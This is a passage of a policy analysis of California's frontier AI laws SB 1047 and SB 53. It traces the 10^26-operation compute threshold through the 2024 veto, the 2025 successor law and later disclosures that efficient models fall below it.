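Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill "troublingly vague". The July text defined reasonable assurance only as something short of full or practical certainty. The firm accepted that lawsuits could clarify the law over time, but expected uncertainty to discourage developers in the meantime. It added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly when they carry criminal penalties. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

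The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and replaced the unfamiliar phrase with one that courts apply constantly. This met the objection to the wording but did less to resolve the objection about uncertainty, because no court had decided what a reasonable company does to find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Gandhi answered that many of the top developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models and reduce the risks, so the bill demanded nothing impossible. This is a good reply to the claim that developers could not comply, but it does not establish how much testing is enough. A law that specified this would have been easier to plan around but would have gone out of date sooner.

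The other fear was that the regulator would grow. The economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball warned that regulators, once created, look for things to regulate. Anthropic raised a similar concern in its July letter, saying that the Division might harm startups and independent developers because of its opinions or political agenda.

Abolishing the Division reduced the danger, and so did separating guidance from enforcement. The Government Operations Agency would write guidance, subject to the Board's approval, but only the Attorney General could sue a developer under the law. The guidance also had to concern critical harms, which gave the agency little room to address misinformation or bias. The loosest part of that limit was the last category of critical harm, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which stayed in the bill although Anthropic had asked the legislature to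 delete it.

### The fate of the U.S. AI Safety Institute

The final text named the U.S. AI Safety Institute four times. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more favorable to industry, though the center kept evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The change would have mattered little to developers. A court would probably have read the old name as covering the new center, and the bill also required developers to consider guidance from NIST, the state agency and other standards bodies. The agency would have had a harder problem, because its guidance and its audit rules both had to be "at a minimum" consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST. That wording suggests that California could have been stricter. But if the federal center had dropped a recommended test as unnecessary, a developer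 could have argued that state guidance still recommending it was inconsistent with the federal advice. The outside standards that Wiener had presented as a way for the law to keep up with the science could also have changed with the administration in Washington.

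## The veto, the successor law and the threshold's record, September 2024 to December 2026

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom faulted the adaptability of SB 1047, which Wiener had called flexible. "Adaptability is critical," Newsom wrote, and any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models, but not the revised computing thresholds it would have had to approve every year.

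### Newsom's objections

If Newsom meant only that a number chosen in 2024 would become outdated, he overlooked that the bill let the agency change the number of operations that brought a model under the law. But he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The agency could not have resolved that complaint, because it had no power to replace the number with a test based on how people used the model.

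Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the veto message with his comments between the paragraphs. He replied that anyone can use an available general model for almost anything, so rules about particular uses come too late to prevent a catastrophe. He had the better argument on the harms in SB 1047, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for customer service. Newsom's approach suits medical records or lending decisions, which the bill did not cover.

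Newsom also objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their capabilities were developing. The revision power partly met this objection because the agency would have had to consult the scientific literature, so its first revised threshold should have rested on better evidence than the original. But a revision would not have improved the evidence behind the original 10^26 threshold or the duties that applied in the meantime.

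Newsom's remaining objection was that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. The agency's power to revise the compute threshold did little to address this, because the agency could not change the $100 million cost floor.

Mowshowitz did not believe this objection was a real reason for the veto. Weeks earlier Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", and a bill that also covered small developers would have had a larger one. Mowshowitz suspected lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambition, and Dean Ball was the only person he found who took even some of Newsom's words as genuine. Mowshowitz may well have been right about the motive, but the objection still described a real gap in the bill.

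### The replies from Wiener and the sponsors

Wiener answered the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He observed that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. He wrote that leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill, so it was "patently absurd" to suggest it lacked empirical evidence. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend it.

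The three sponsors added statements to the same release. Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Gandhi, of Encode Justice, warned of attacks on the power grid and the financial system. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the technology industry's money. Her group's separate release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), said that 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill.

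Nobody in either release mentioned that the threshold could change. The background notes to Wiener's statement repeated that the bill would cover only systems costing more than $100 million to train, which was what Newsom had objected to. A press release on the day of a defeat is an unlikely place to explain a rulemaking power, but Wiener had made the argument to Y Combinator in July, and it was meant to answer the concern Newsom had now raised.

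### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. It published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

The group considered thresholds imperfect but necessary. It advised lawmakers to provide a way to adapt them over time, including replacing the metric if it stopped working. This advice went further than SB 1047, which would have let its agency change the number but not the metric.

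The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, agreed in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It said a computing threshold could become obsolete if training became more efficient or if developers used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Developers might also get better results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. LawAI concluded that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete", so being easy to update should be a core part of its design. It still preferred thresholds based on computation, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

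### The Attorney General's power in SB 53

Wiener returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, at first a narrower bill about whistleblowers and the public computing cluster CalCompute. In July he expanded it to require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, a change he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). He credited the working group's report and called the bill a work in progress. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, joined by the Secure AI Project.

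SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care and the evolving guidance meant to inform it. Developers would explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but the state would not prescribe a standard. The bill at first kept the adjustable definition. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, the bill applied to any "large developer" that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation every year.

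Much of the wording came from SB 1047, including the fallback that kept the old definition in force if the regulator did nothing. Some of the new wording addressed complaints about the earlier bill. The Attorney General had to aim for definitions that were simple, that a company could apply to itself before training began, and that outsiders could verify. These criteria would have helped companies plan training runs, and the difficulty of planning had been a major part of the startups' case against a movable threshold.

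The new limit on the power was also better designed. SB 1047 had excluded cheap models, whoever made them, while the July text stopped the Attorney General from adding developers that were less well-resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal. The limit would not have protected a rich company with a cheap but very capable model.

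The power lasted about two months. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that amendments made "to address opposition concerns" had removed it. Instead, the state Department of Technology would send yearly recommendations to the legislature. The same amendments removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, written for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

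| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the definition | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature |
| First step due | New regulations by January 1, 2027 | New regulations possible by January 1, 2027 | Recommendations by January 1, 2027 |
| What still needs a new law | Any change to the cost floors | Adding poorer developers or those well behind the frontier | Any change |

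In 2024 the Chamber of Commerce coalition predicted that a threshold like 10^26 would soon force the legislature to change the law again. The coalition also opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. The amendments left a new law as the only way to change the threshold.

### The first recommendations

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) summarizes its two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer," which has more duties, also has annual revenue above $500 million.

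The review section, which the California Department of Technology publishes, requires the department to recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions, using criteria much like those in the July bill. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition, as far as is consistent with the law's purposes. The department invited public comments until June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists January 1, 2027 as the first deadline and showed no filing as of August 7, 2026.

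Even a prompt and sensible report would lead to change slowly. New California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so a bill based on the first recommendations would probably not apply until 2028. The legislature can change any part of the law, including the revenue line, which gives it more power than SB 1047's agency would have had. But it always had that power, and a yearly report only gives it a reason to consider using it.

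The criteria also support keeping a threshold based on the number of operations, because a company can calculate that number before training. Outsiders have more trouble verifying it, as Anthropic made clear in December 2026.

### What happened to 10^26

When SB 53 was new, its threshold seemed likely to cover more and more frontier models. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 operations, but it said other major developers would probably cross that threshold soon. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

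Carnegie also saw the opposite danger, that the threshold could miss risky models. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although a U.S. government center had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Better methods might also allow more capable and riskier models to fall below it.

On December 4, 2026, within the law's first year, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own account of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

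The next day *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a clarification that the figure included reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. This matters in California because SB 53 also counts that stage. A reply noted that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models might still be above the threshold.

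Rapid progress in training efficiency makes the result less surprising. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models from different years. They estimated that training methods were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 2.8 × 10^24, one thirty-sixth as many. The estimate is rough, but even a rate half as fast would leave a 2024 threshold far out of date.

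SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because a single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer and Anthropic's revenue is well above $500 million. But another September 2025 amendment excluded models below the threshold from the law. The July text had required large developers to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model they released, with the results of any risk assessment. The signed law requires these reports only for models above 10^26. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could legally release models below the threshold without them.

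SB 1047 would have missed the same models throughout 2026, because its threshold could not change before January 2027. After that, the agency could have lowered the threshold, but only for models above the $100 million cost floor. At an illustrative price of $2 a chip-hour, that floor excludes models trained with less than about 7 × 10^25 operations. Kaplan wrote that many of the Claude models had used "considerably less" than 10^26.

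Two designs that Wiener abandoned would have kept up better as capable models became cheaper to train. The performance clause of spring 2024 would have covered efficient models that met its fixed standard. The Attorney General's power of July 2025 could also have reached Anthropic's smaller models, since the company is both rich and at the frontier. Wiener dropped the clause to protect startups and the power to satisfy opponents.

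Kaplan was mainly discussing a possible replacement for such counts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Replacing the 10^26 line with a limit on loss would capture gains from more efficient pretraining, which a count of operations misses, but it would ignore whatever a model learned during reinforcement learning. Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but saw real drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

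### Who the law should cover

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, described the problem that had divided Wiener and his critics from the start (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). A government may entrench policies that do not work if it acts too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues, including Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, thought SB 53 eased this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also warned that early choices, such as which companies to cover, would shape how California manages these risks "for years to come".

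A threshold that misses frontier models undermines that plan, because the department loses evidence about the models that would justify changing the threshold. The department can learn about them from other sources, as everyone did from Kaplan, but only when a company chooses to publish.

Other states have since followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares its law with those of New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that bases its threshold on spending rather than computation, covering any company that spent $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on one model. Reason, a free-market think tank, wanted states to keep their definitions aligned with national and international standards. That would make compliance easier,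 but states that share a threshold each have a reason not to be the first to change it.

By November 2026 Newsom wanted a much stronger law. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office announced recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which would have revised SB 1047's thresholds. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. It could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 had also required independent audits and a shutdown capability, but it had let each developer write its own protocol. State standards would revive the worry of 2024 in a stronger form, because the state would have to keep them current.

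### Wiener's position after his election to Congress

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's former House seat that same month. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he called for a strong federal regulator, testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a mandatory kill switch. "We need to slow this down," he said. Opponents criticized the more than $3 million that a nonprofit substantially funded by Anthropic had given in support of his campaign. Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first lawmaker to pass AI regulation.

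On December 3 he went further at an Axios event. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called on lawmakers to cap the computation used for AI research, development and training, and to steer computation toward consumer products and safety research. He also wanted to block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do. He said Congress should act within its first 100 days because it could not "take a year or two to figure it out". SB 1047 would have given its agency more than two years before the first revision.

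Wiener could defend a rough number in 2024 because crossing it would only have triggered duties such as testing. His new proposal, a cap, would forbid the work itself, so it would stop useful research if set too low and achieve nothing if set too high. The case for a quick and reliable way to revise the number is therefore stronger for the cap than for the 2024 bill. In Lotz's account, Wiener gave neither a figure for the cap nor a method for changing it.

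A cap is also harder to enforce because frontier models can need fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN feared that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. That is a serious problem for a limit on single training runs, but less so for a cap on a company's total computation, because such a cap also covers the experiments that produce better methods, and Kaplan still considered computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

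Wiener opposed any broad federal override of state AI laws, arguing that states serve as laboratories, but Congress was considering more than one. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The Senate draft offered much of the federal authority Wiener wanted, but accepting it would have meant giving up state laws like his own. As a new member, he would also have limited influence over the bargain. Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (2026) pointed out that writing the first state AI safety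 law does not guarantee a freshman power over AI in Congress.
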